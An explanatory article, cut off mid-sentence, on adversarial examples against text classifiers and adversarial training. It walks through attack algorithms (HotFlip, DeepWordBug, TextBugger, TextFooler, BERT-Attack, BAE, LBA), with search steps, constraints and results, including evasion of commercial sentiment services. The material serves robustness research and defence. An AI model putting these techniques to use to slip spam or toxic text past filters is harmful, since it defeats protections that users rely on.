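# Adversarial examples in natural language processing and their use in training robust models

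## What an adversarial example is when the input is text

An adversarial example in natural language processing (NLP) is a text that a model gets wrong although the correct answer is clear to a human reader. Someone makes it on purpose, either by slightly altering an ordinary text or by writing a new one. The models concerned do tasks that have a right answer, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, whether a comment is toxic, or whether one sentence follows from another. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, labelled with their correct answers, to a model's training data in the hope that the model stops making those mistakes.

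### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label the three-word film review "Great character interaction" as either "positive" or "negative". It computes a probability for each label and picks the label with the highest one. It learns to do this from thousands of reviews that already have the correct label. Researchers call this labeling "annotation".

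A neural network calculates with numbers, so it first replaces each word, or part of a word, with a word vector (also called an embedding), a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The vector for "great" is therefore close to the vector for "superb", but it may also be close to the vector for "terrible", because reviewers use "great" and "terrible" in the same kinds of sentence.

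The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the review above, the loss is about 0.11, and if it gives 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number in the calculation, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Training computes the gradient for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and compute the gradient for the input. This gradient shows in which direction to change the vector for "great" to raise the loss and move the model's output towards "negative".

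### Spam filters, then images

Spammers were altering texts to get past classifiers well before the term "adversarial example" was in use. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers beat the email filters of the time, which added up the evidence for spam word by word. Spammers inserted words typical of legitimate mail and broke up suspicious words with punctuation. When engineers updated the filters to catch these tricks, spammers found others. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek) studies the insertion of legitimate-looking words in detail.

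Dalvi and colleagues modeled the contest as a game. The spammer gains something when a message gets through, loses something with each change, and leaves the message alone if changing it would lose him more than he would gain. His purpose also limits the changes, because an email too garbled to sell the product is worthless to him. Most later definitions of an attack on text include a similar limit. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its beginning to 2004 because of this early work and call the more common date of 2014 a misconception.

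The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images that they had changed imperceptibly and that a network then misclassified. For an image $x$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network give $x + r$ a wrong label they had chosen. They found such a change, and one that was hard to see, for every sample in every network they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, so the errors were not due to one unlucky training run. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input very close to a real one, and credits the 2013 paper with first observing them.

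Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y$ is the correct label, and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the input $x$. The method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. These small changes can do a lot of damage because there are so many pixels. If a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave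 enough like this simple model to share its weakness. They changed a network's answer on one photograph with an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

### Why the idea does not carry over directly

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why methods for images fail on words. The first is that pixel values are continuous, whereas words are discrete. An attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter, but there is no word 1% of the way from "great" to "dull". Word vectors are continuous, so an attacker can move the vector for "great" along the gradient, but the result will almost always be a vector that matches no word and so can't be typed into a review. The second reason is that readers see any change to a letter or a word, and a spelling checker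 may catch it too. The third is that a small change can reverse the meaning of a text, as deleting "not" from a review does, whereas changing a single pixel doesn't change which animal a picture shows.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that if no change to a text is invisible, researchers have to specify which visible changes an adversarial example may contain. They have given two broad answers, according to *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for TextAttack, a software library that runs such attacks. Some accept an altered text that looks nearly the same as the original, such as one with a typo or two. Others accept one that means the same, such as a paraphrase or a sentence with a few words replaced by synonyms.

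### The goal and the four constraints

Morris and colleagues turned this into a general definition. Let $F$ be the model, $x$ a text that it labels correctly and $x_{adv}$ the altered version. An attack is a procedure that searches for a perturbation, that is, a change from $x$ to $x_{adv}$, which satisfies

$$G(F, x_{adv}) = \text{true} \quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x, x_{adv}) = \text{true for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

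The goal function $G$ checks whether the model has made the mistake the attacker wants. Each constraint $C_i$ compares the two texts and checks whether the change is permissible. Dropping a constraint makes the search easier, so two attacks with the same goal may have very different results merely because one allows more changes. Morris and colleagues sort the constraints in use into four kinds. Three of the violations below come from their run of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms, against the language model BERT.

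The first constraint is that the altered text must keep the original's meaning. Attackers impose it so that the correct label won't change, and for most tasks the same meaning does imply the same label. An exception is the task of telling modern English from the English of Shakespeare's day, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. TextFooler broke the constraint when it turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake because the meaning had changed too.

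The second constraint is grammar. The attack changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical. A grammatical error doesn't always change the meaning, and whether it matters depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct sentences, but a spammer may not.

The third constraint requires character-level overlap with the original text. A common measure is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Morris and colleagues illustrate a violation with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", in which the last words become "a 5umm3r's day" and the other words are similarly garbled. A reader can still work out the line, but the number of edits is large. Attacks that rely on misspelling need this limit,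 but it makes little sense for paraphrases, because a good paraphrase may share few letters with its source.

Last, the altered text should not make a reader suspect tampering. The running example fails this requirement. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative. "Gargantuan" is a synonym of "great" in the sense of "very large", which is not what the reviewer meant. The sentence is grammatical, and most people could guess its meaning, but few would believe that a reviewer wrote it. What looks suspicious depends on the setting, since a sentence that passes in a small child's homework may stand out in an academic paper. Sometimes suspicion does not matter, as when people download a pirated document, know that someone has altered it, and do not mind.

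The formal definition does not include a human reader. A program has to check the constraints, so it replaces human judgment with stand-ins such as a grammar checker or a similarity score between vectors. An altered text may pass these checks even if a reader would no longer give it the original label. A valid example is an altered text that human readers still give the original label. An inherited label is the original text's label, copied to the altered version without a new check. Studies with human judges are needed to determine whether the outputs of popular attacks are valid.

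### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute the gradient for the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the model's outputs, either the label alone or the label with probabilities, and has to find out by trial which words matter. The taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same division.

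Biggio and Roli add a middle case, the gray-box attack, in which the attacker knows the type of model but has neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model, attack the substitute with full access and try the results on the real target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples carry over from one model to another, as they did for Szegedy and colleagues' images. Biggio and Roli also point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks a review classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are reviews and can guess fairly well what its training data looked like.

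The white-box case is more informative for a developer because it shows how badly the model can fail when the attacker has every advantage. A spammer usually lacks the access it requires. Dalvi and colleagues assumed in their 2004 spam game that each side knew all of the other's parameters, though they thought this unlikely in practice.

Attacks also differ in their goal function. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Zhang and colleagues note that there is no difference when a task has only two labels, since a positive review can only become negative. The difference matters with three labels, as in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Changing "contradicts" to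 "follows" is harder than changing it to whichever of the other two labels is easier to reach. In the security literature, Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for an attack on particular texts or users.

### Three measures on 100 reviews

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered test reviews correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. The attack leaves the other 10 alone, since the model already gets them wrong, and searches for an adversarial version of each of the 90. It finds one for 63 of them. The attack success rate is then 63 out of 90, or 70%. The model still labels 27 reviews correctly after the attack has done its search, and since this measure counts all the test texts, its accuracy under attack is 27 out of 100, or 27%. The three figures hang together:

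$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}) = 0.90 \times 0.30 = 0.27$$

The two attack figures can mislead because they have different denominators. Suppose a second classifier labels only 60 reviews correctly and the attack changes its answer on 33 of them. Its accuracy under attack is also 27%, but its attack success rate is 55%. This makes it look more robust than the first model, although it classifies the same number of reviews correctly under attack and is far less accurate on ordinary reviews.

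TextAttack reports an attack on a small neural network trained on film reviews. The attack, DeepWordBug, alters characters within words. The network labelled 157 of 200 reviews correctly (78.5%) before the attack. DeepWordBug succeeded on 128 of those 157 (81.5%), reducing the network's accuracy to 14.5% (29 of 200). On average, it changed 15.5% of the words, or about three in a 19-word review, and needed about 33 queries to the model for each success.

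Both attack figures depend on the particular attack used as well as the model. The accuracy under attack can be too high because a more thorough search might find adversarial versions of reviews on which this one failed. It can also be too low because the texts counted as successes can include some that passed the programmed constraints but aren't valid adversarial examples.

### Why such examples go into training

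Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a sample of texts that people have written. Hardly anyone writes "Gargantuan character interaction", so the model can be wrong about it without raising that average. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an ordinary input will hardly ever hit. In their tests on handwritten digits, a small network made no errors on its training images when they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but smaller adversarial changes, averaging 0.058, made it misclassify all of them.

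So random variation cannot replace a search for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested this in training. A network without special training misclassified 89.4% of digits altered with the fast gradient sign method. Training on randomly perturbed digits left the error rate at 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Training on adversarial examples, continually regenerated against the current network, reduced it to 17.9%. They weighted the ordinary and altered images equally in the loss, and similar mixtures remain common. Whether the gain is as large for text has to be judged from training experiments on text, and the end of this section explains one respect in which digits were an easy case.

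Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the whole procedure into one formula, the min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The pair $(x, y)$ is an input and its correct label, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. $L$ is the loss, and $\theta$ again denotes the parameters. The attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ from the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Removing the inner maximum and setting $\delta$ to zero gives ordinary training.

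The inner part of the formula is an attack: it finds the permissible change to a given review that most raises the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the average of these worst losses. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of inputs and taking one training step on the results. If the worst loss became small enough for every input, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ could fool the model. But an attack only approximates the worst loss. Mądry and colleagues had good evidence that the approximation is close for images, since searches from many random starting points ended at very similar losses. Even so, their best network for small colour photographs was only 46% accurate under their strongest attack.

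With text, the plus sign needs a new reading, because one cannot add a number to a word. Either $\delta$ is a shift of the word vectors, or the inner step picks the worst text from a set $\mathcal{S}(x)$ of altered versions of $x$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \Big]$$

In this second version, $\mathcal{S}(x)$ contains exactly the texts that satisfy the constraints $C_1, \dots, C_n$. A loose constraint on meaning therefore makes the attack look more successful than it is and also changes what the model learns.

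The reason is that the inner step replaces the text but keeps its label $y$, so the objective assumes that $y$ is correct for every text in the set. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their method replaces the human annotator with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. The rule was safe for their images of digits. Each pixel is in effect either ink or paper, a shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot turn one into the other, and people can easily read the altered images. But a small edit to a film review can change its correct label, and a model that trains on the baffling motorbike example with its inherited label learns to classify it as praise.

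## Attack experiments that change letters and words

Testing a model and training it on adversarial examples both require a program that finds harmful edits, and the number of possible edits is enormous. Suppose a text has $m$ words and each word has $T$ acceptable substitutes. Every position then offers $T+1$ choices, because the original word can also stay, and the text has

$$(T+1)^m$$

versions. A 20-word film review with 10 substitutes per word has $11^{20}$ of them, or about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$. A classifier that labelled 1,000 versions a second would need some 21 billion years to get through them. Allowing at most three changed words still leaves about 1.16 million. Practical attacks find a harmful version of such a review after anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand tries. The ones described here edit letters and words where they stand, whereas attacks that add or rewrite whole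 sentences have to search in other ways.

### The parts of an attack

Besides a goal function and constraints, an attack needs a transformation and a search method (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020, *TextAttack*). The transformation generates candidate edits, for example by listing the 50 words whose vectors are closest to that of "great". The search method decides which candidates to try, in what order, and which to keep. Since the goal is nearly always a wrong label, attacks differ mainly in their search method, transformation and constraints. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from these parts in the TextAttack library, so a researcher can replace one part without changing the others.

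At each step, a greedy search makes the single edit that most damages the prediction of the victim model (the model under attack), and it never undoes that edit. A beam search keeps several partly altered versions of the text and edits each of them further. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack requires in queries, meaning texts submitted to the victim model.

### Estimating the gain from a letter swap

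An attacker with access to the gradient can avoid most of the trial and error. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a model that reads text one character at a time. Such a model represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the alphabet with a 1 in that character's place and 0 everywhere else. Changing an "a" to a "b" lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss $J$ rises with each entry, so the estimated effect of the swap is

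$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the vector for the $j$-th character of the $i$-th word. If the two derivatives were 0.9 for "b" and −0.2 for "a", the swap would raise the loss by an estimated 1.1. HotFlip computes this difference for every position and every letter and chooses the largest.

HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible letter swap from one forward and one backward run of the model. Trying each swap separately on a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, would take 13,800 runs. The estimates are imprecise because a gradient describes very small changes, while a swap is a full step from 0 to 1. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap and uses a beam search, which keeps 10 versions of the text, to find swaps that work well together. It treats an inserted or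 deleted letter as a series of swaps, since all the later letters of the word move by one place.

The attacked model was a neural network that sorted short news texts from the AG's News collection into four topics. It correctly labelled 91.73% of the unaltered test texts. HotFlip's success rate against it was 98.16%. If that rate counts only texts that the network had first labelled correctly, accuracy under attack was below 2%. In a run on a tenth of the test set, where the attack could alter up to 10% of the characters, it altered 4.18% on average. Sometimes changing one letter was enough to change the label. Replacing "mood" with "mooP" in a report on the 100th birthday of Soweto changed the network's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Science/Technology" with 95%.

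Changing a single letter can have a large effect because this kind of network builds a word's vector from its letters, so a small change in spelling may place the vector near those of unrelated words. When "local" became "loral", its nearest neighbours were words such as "moral" and "coral".

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried HotFlip on whole words, against a sentiment classifier. They required each replacement to have a similar vector to the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". With one or two replacements they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one example, a review called "enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, and the classifier switched its label from negative to positive when "good" was changed to "terrific". The difference between 98% for letters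 and 2% for words is partly due to the type of edit, but the word experiment also used a different model, far fewer edits and far stricter constraints.

### Misspellings without access to the model

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, the black-box attack behind the 200-review example above. The simplest version scores each word by replacing it with a placeholder for "unknown word" and measuring how far the model's score for its original answer falls. Other versions compare the model's score for the text up to and including the word with its score for the text ending just before it, or compare the text from the word onwards with the text starting just after it. The attack then misspells the highest-scoring words by swapping two neighbouring letters, or by substituting, deleting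 or inserting one, so "Artist" might become "Artsit" or "Artst".

Typos work on word-level models because they almost always produce a string outside the model's dictionary, and the model gives all such strings the same "unknown" vector. The dictionary has perhaps 50,000 entries, while there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters. A reader can still recognize "artist" with two letters transposed, but the model can't distinguish it from any other unknown string. This also explains why the kind of typo made little difference in Gao and colleagues' tests, while the choice of which words to alter made a large one.

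The word-level model under attack was an LSTM, a network that reads a text in order and carries information forward from word to word. With at most 30 edits per text, its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3% on AG's News and from 96.4% to 25.8% on the Enron emails, where the task was to detect spam. Thirty edits to randomly chosen words left it at 67.8% on the emails. A network that read characters, and so needed no dictionary, was also vulnerable, falling from 90.0% to 30.8% on the news texts. The attack needs only about one query per word of text.

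However, the limit of 30 edits allowed large changes to short texts. An AG's News text averages 41 words, and each edit can go to a different word, so the attack could misspell nearly three quarters of them. In a 190-word Enron email, 30 edits can affect at most 16% of the words. The email result is therefore better evidence that small edits do damage.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that first submits each sentence of a document to the model on its own and ranks the sentences by how strongly the model gives them the document's label. Within a sentence, it ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the model's confidence. Starting with the top-ranked word, it tries five edits, which for "foolish" might be "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". It keeps the edit that most lowers the probability of the correct label, then moves to the next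 word. The attack succeeds when the label changes and fails if the text's similarity to the original falls below 0.8 first. It measures similarity with a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, and compares the two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Li and colleagues attacked commercial sentiment services in 2018, using long film reviews from IMDB. Amazon's accuracy fell from 75.3% to zero with 1.2% of the words changed, and Microsoft's fell from 89.6% to zero with 5.7% changed. Google's service was more resistant. The attack succeeded on 70.1% of the reviews it had labelled correctly, which reduced its accuracy from 85.3% to about 25.5%. Altering a review took an average of 5 to 33 seconds, depending on the service. The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the faults in their next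 versions, so these figures describe only the services of that year.

The same experiments confirm that a model that withstands careless typing may still fail against a deliberate attacker. When Li and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words, they fooled their own three test models on at most 2.7% of texts. TextBugger, with access to the models' gradients, altered about 10% of the words or fewer and fooled the same models on 80% to 95% of texts.

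### Breeding combinations of synonyms

In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) replaced words with synonyms instead of misspelling them. They used word vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which draws synonyms together and pushes words of opposite meaning apart, so that "terrible" would not be a neighbour of "great".

The attack searches with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by selection and recombination. Its basic step changes one word, picked at random but favouring words with many close neighbours. It finds that word's eight nearest neighbours, then uses a language model, which estimates how likely a word is in its context, to keep the four that fit the sentence best. It queries the victim model with each of the four and adopts the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

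The first generation consists of 60 versions of the original, each with one such word change. If the most harmful version fools the victim model, the search ends. Otherwise that version survives into the next generation, and the attack fills the other 59 places with "children". Each child has two parents, and more harmful versions are more likely to be chosen as parents. The child takes each word at random from one parent or the other, then undergoes one more change. It can therefore combine a replacement from the beginning of one version with a replacement from the end of another. The search runs for up to 20 generations, each of which takes about 300 queries at these settings.

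The film-review attack targeted an LSTM with 90% accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews. It succeeded on 97% of the reviews the model had labelled correctly, which implies about 3% accuracy under attack, and changed 14.7% of the words. In one review, it replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" three times, "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The model's prediction went from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive, although the altered review is just as negative. Applying the one-word step greedily, without a population, succeeded on only 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words.

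Natural language inference was harder to attack. The target model had 83% accuracy on unaltered pairs from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and the attack could change only the second sentence, which averaged nine words. An attack succeeded only if it changed the model's label from "follows" to "contradicts" or the reverse; a change to "neutral" did not count. The attack succeeded on 70% of the pairs, with 23% of the words changed.

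### Ranking words and replacing them one by one

TextFooler, which produced the "Gargantuan character interaction" example, gives up the population and goes through the words in order of importance. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, define the importance of a word $w_i$ in a text $X$ with correct label $Y$ by deleting it:

$$I_{w_i} = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}) & \text{if the label stays } Y,\\[4pt] \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big) & \text{if it becomes } \bar Y. \end{cases}$$

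$F_Y$ is the model's probability for label $Y$, and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ is the text without the word $w_i$. The extra term in the second line ranks words higher if removing them changes the model's answer.

Take the review "A moving story with superb acting". All the probabilities and similarity scores in this example are invented. A classifier gives the review a 0.94 probability of being positive and 0.06 of being negative. The attack deletes each word in turn:

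| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| moving | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| acting | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| story | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| with | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Removing "superb" changes the label, so the score is the sum of both terms, (0.94 − 0.46) + (0.54 − 0.06) = 0.96. The attack drops "A" and "with" from the list because replacing such common words tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

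The attack starts with "superb" and looks up its nearest neighbours among counter-fitted word vectors, taking at most 50 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Suppose it finds "excellent", "magnificent", "splendid", "grand" and "superbly". The part-of-speech check removes "superbly", which is an adverb. The other four produce sentences that a sentence encoder rates as similar enough to the original, and the classifier gives them positive probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.83 and 0.68. All are above 0.5, so the label has not changed. The attack keeps "grand", which gives the lowest positive probability.

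With "A moving story with grand acting" as the current text, the attack next tries to replace "moving". The candidates are "touching" (0.66), "stirring" (0.55), "poignant" (0.44) and "shifting" (0.31). Both "poignant" and "shifting" make the classifier output "negative", so the attack now chooses the word whose sentence is most similar to the original, rather than the most harmful word. The similarity score is 0.90 for "poignant" and 0.82 for "shifting", so the attack returns "A poignant story with grand acting".

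A reader would still call that review positive. The attack changed two of six words and used 15 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and eight for the candidates. The search is greedy, so it did not go back to test "splendid" with "poignant", a combination that might have fooled the classifier and would have read better. If "poignant" had not been in the list of neighbours, the attack would have returned "A shifting story with grand acting", which no longer clearly gives the same praise.

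Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against several models, including BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of text and then adapted to each task. On short film reviews averaging 20 words, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, and TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words and used 166 queries per review. On IMDB, where reviews average 215 words, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 6.1% of the words changed and 1,134 queries per review. An LSTM's accuracy on the IMDB reviews fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. On SNLI, where TextFooler could change only the second sentence of each pair, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%.

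"Is BERT Really Robust?" also reports results with parts of the attack removed. When the attack picked words at random instead of ranking them, and changed the same share of words, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% with ranking. With ranking but no check on sentence similarity, accuracy fell to 6.2%, but the altered reviews were less similar to the originals. Ranking therefore accounts for most of the drop in accuracy, though part of it depends on how much change the constraints allow. Studies with human judges have found that many outputs of these attacks change the meaning of the original text.

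Synonym attacks appear to transfer less well between models than misspellings do. IMDB reviews altered with synonyms to fool BERT rarely fooled two other networks, whose accuracy remained at 84.1% and 85.1%. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, DeepWordBug's misspellings reduced the accuracy of other LSTMs from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. This is probably because any word-level model treats a misspelled word as "unknown", while a synonym exploits what a particular model has learned. The comparison is loose because Gao and colleagues transferred examples between similar networks.

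PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), an attack that Ren and colleagues published in 2019, takes its substitutes from a synonym dictionary instead of from word vectors.

### Substitutes from a language model

A synonym chosen from a list may not fit the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "The restaurant service was poor", where "broke" is a near-synonym of "poor" but doesn't fit. BAE and the very similar BERT-Attack, published the same year, get their candidate words from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. BERT is itself a masked language model, so an attacker can use one copy of BERT to attack another.

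*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by blanking them out one at a time and recording how much the victim's score falls. It then runs the language model on the original sentence, with nothing blanked out, and takes the words rated most likely at each position. The original word stays in place because, if "cat" were blanked out of "I like the cat", the language model would rate "dog" just as highly. One run of the language model supplies candidates for the whole text, and the attack needs no further checks on grammar or similarity while it tries them. For sentiment tasks, it uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because a language model does not distinguish them from synonyms.

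Li and colleagues compared three attacks on BERT. The genetic attack's IMDB figures rest on only 50 reviews, because of its cost.

| Data and clean accuracy | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 95.6% | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| IMDB reviews, 90.9% | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
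| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| AG's News, 94.2% | Genetic | 51.0% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| | TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| | BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

BERT-Attack lowers accuracy only slightly more than TextFooler does, but it changes fewer words and needs about 40% to 60% fewer queries. On SNLI, it was weaker when altering the second sentence, leaving BERT with 7.4% accuracy compared with 4.0% for TextFooler, though it again changed fewer words. Even a few hundred queries per text add up when an attack has to supply training data for a whole collection, so researchers later built A2T, an attack that needs less computation, for that purpose.

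Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE attack masks the word it replaces, which makes it especially prone to substitutes that fit the sentence but change its meaning. In "the food was ___", for example, a language model may well suggest "bad" in place of "good". BAE relies on a sentence encoder and a part-of-speech check to reject such candidates. It can also insert words. It changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This beautiful movie offers many pleasant delights and surprises", which BERT labelled negative. TextFooler's version of the same sentence was "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises".

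BAE's strength came from its insertions. On IMDB reviews where BERT's clean accuracy was 85.0%, replacement alone reduced accuracy to 46.0%, while TextFooler reduced it to 32.0%. Replacing a word and inserting another next to it reduced accuracy to 16.0%. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that replacement was weak here because the attacker and victim both started from the same BERT and so treat the suggested words alike. However, Li and colleagues did well with the same pairing, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

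Under attack by TextFooler, BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 32.0% in this experiment and to 13.6% in Jin and colleagues' own. The attack, model and dataset are nominally the same in both, so the difference must come from settings such as how the victim was trained, which reviews were sampled or how strict the constraints were. This difference is larger than most gaps between rival attacks, so only figures from the same experiment are safe to compare. The definition of attack success rate also varies. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), which also uses TextFooler, divides the number of successes by the number of all test texts, not just those the model first labelled correctly. In the earlier example of 100 reviews, this would give an attack success rate of 63% instead of 70%.

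### Attacks that see only the label

All the black-box attacks above need the model's probabilities. Many services return only a label, and deleting one word rarely changes that, so the attacker cannot rank the words. Label-only attacks (also called hard-label attacks) therefore start by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes, which usually takes far more edits than necessary. They then restore original words or try better synonyms, keeping only versions that the model still gets wrong.

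The repair can take thousands of queries. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, aimed to make do with a few hundred or fewer. Earlier methods settle one word at a time and don't return to it. LBA keeps every changed position open and samples from the possible combinations. At each step it picks one changed word at random and proposes another synonym. It then computes an acceptance rate from the current version $x^*$ and the candidate $x'$:

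$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x^* \mid x')}{\pi(x^*)\, g(x' \mid x^*)}\right)$$

The function $\pi$ estimates how good an adversarial example a version would make, and $g$ is a correction that depends on how similar the two versions are to the original. The attack draws a random number and accepts the candidate if $\alpha$ is larger. It therefore occasionally accepts an unpromising candidate, which makes the search less likely to get stuck. Only accepted candidates go to the victim model, which reduces the number of queries.

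The estimate $\pi$ is the product of two quantities. The first reflects how often a change at that position has appeared in versions that fooled the model, and the attack updates this quantity as the model returns outputs. The second is a weighted score for the text itself, with half the weight on changing fewer words, a quarter on similarity in meaning, and the rest on grammar and fluency.

Guo and colleagues tested three query limits on 500 texts from each of four collections. These are the results against BERT at the lowest limit:

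| Data | Query limit | Success rate of label-only attacks | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by the best earlier label-only attack | TextFooler's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 13.7% |
| AG's News | 100 | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 200 | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| IMDB reviews | 400 | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% | 40.3% |

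All the label-only attacks have the same success rate because Guo and colleagues gave them the same random starting procedure, and a text counts as a success once that procedure has changed the label. LBA improves on the earlier attacks by changing fewer words, but its advantage shrinks when more queries are allowed. With 150 queries on the short reviews, LBA changed 12.1% of the words, while the best earlier attack changed 14.4%.

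TextFooler does much worse even though it has access to the probabilities. It has to use one query per word for ranking before it can replace anything, which takes up much of a small query limit. With 150 queries, its success rate on the short reviews was 73.2%. It also applies a stricter similarity test, rejecting some versions that the label-only attacks accept, so its criterion for success is harder to meet.

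### Large language models as classifiers

Attacks from 2018 to 2020 have remained standard tests. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for instance, evaluates a new defence with TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, all run through the TextAttack library. Most of the published figures for them concern BERT and smaller networks, however. A large language model can do the same tasks when a user asks it whether a review is positive or negative, and Guo and colleagues attacked three such models at their lowest query limits:

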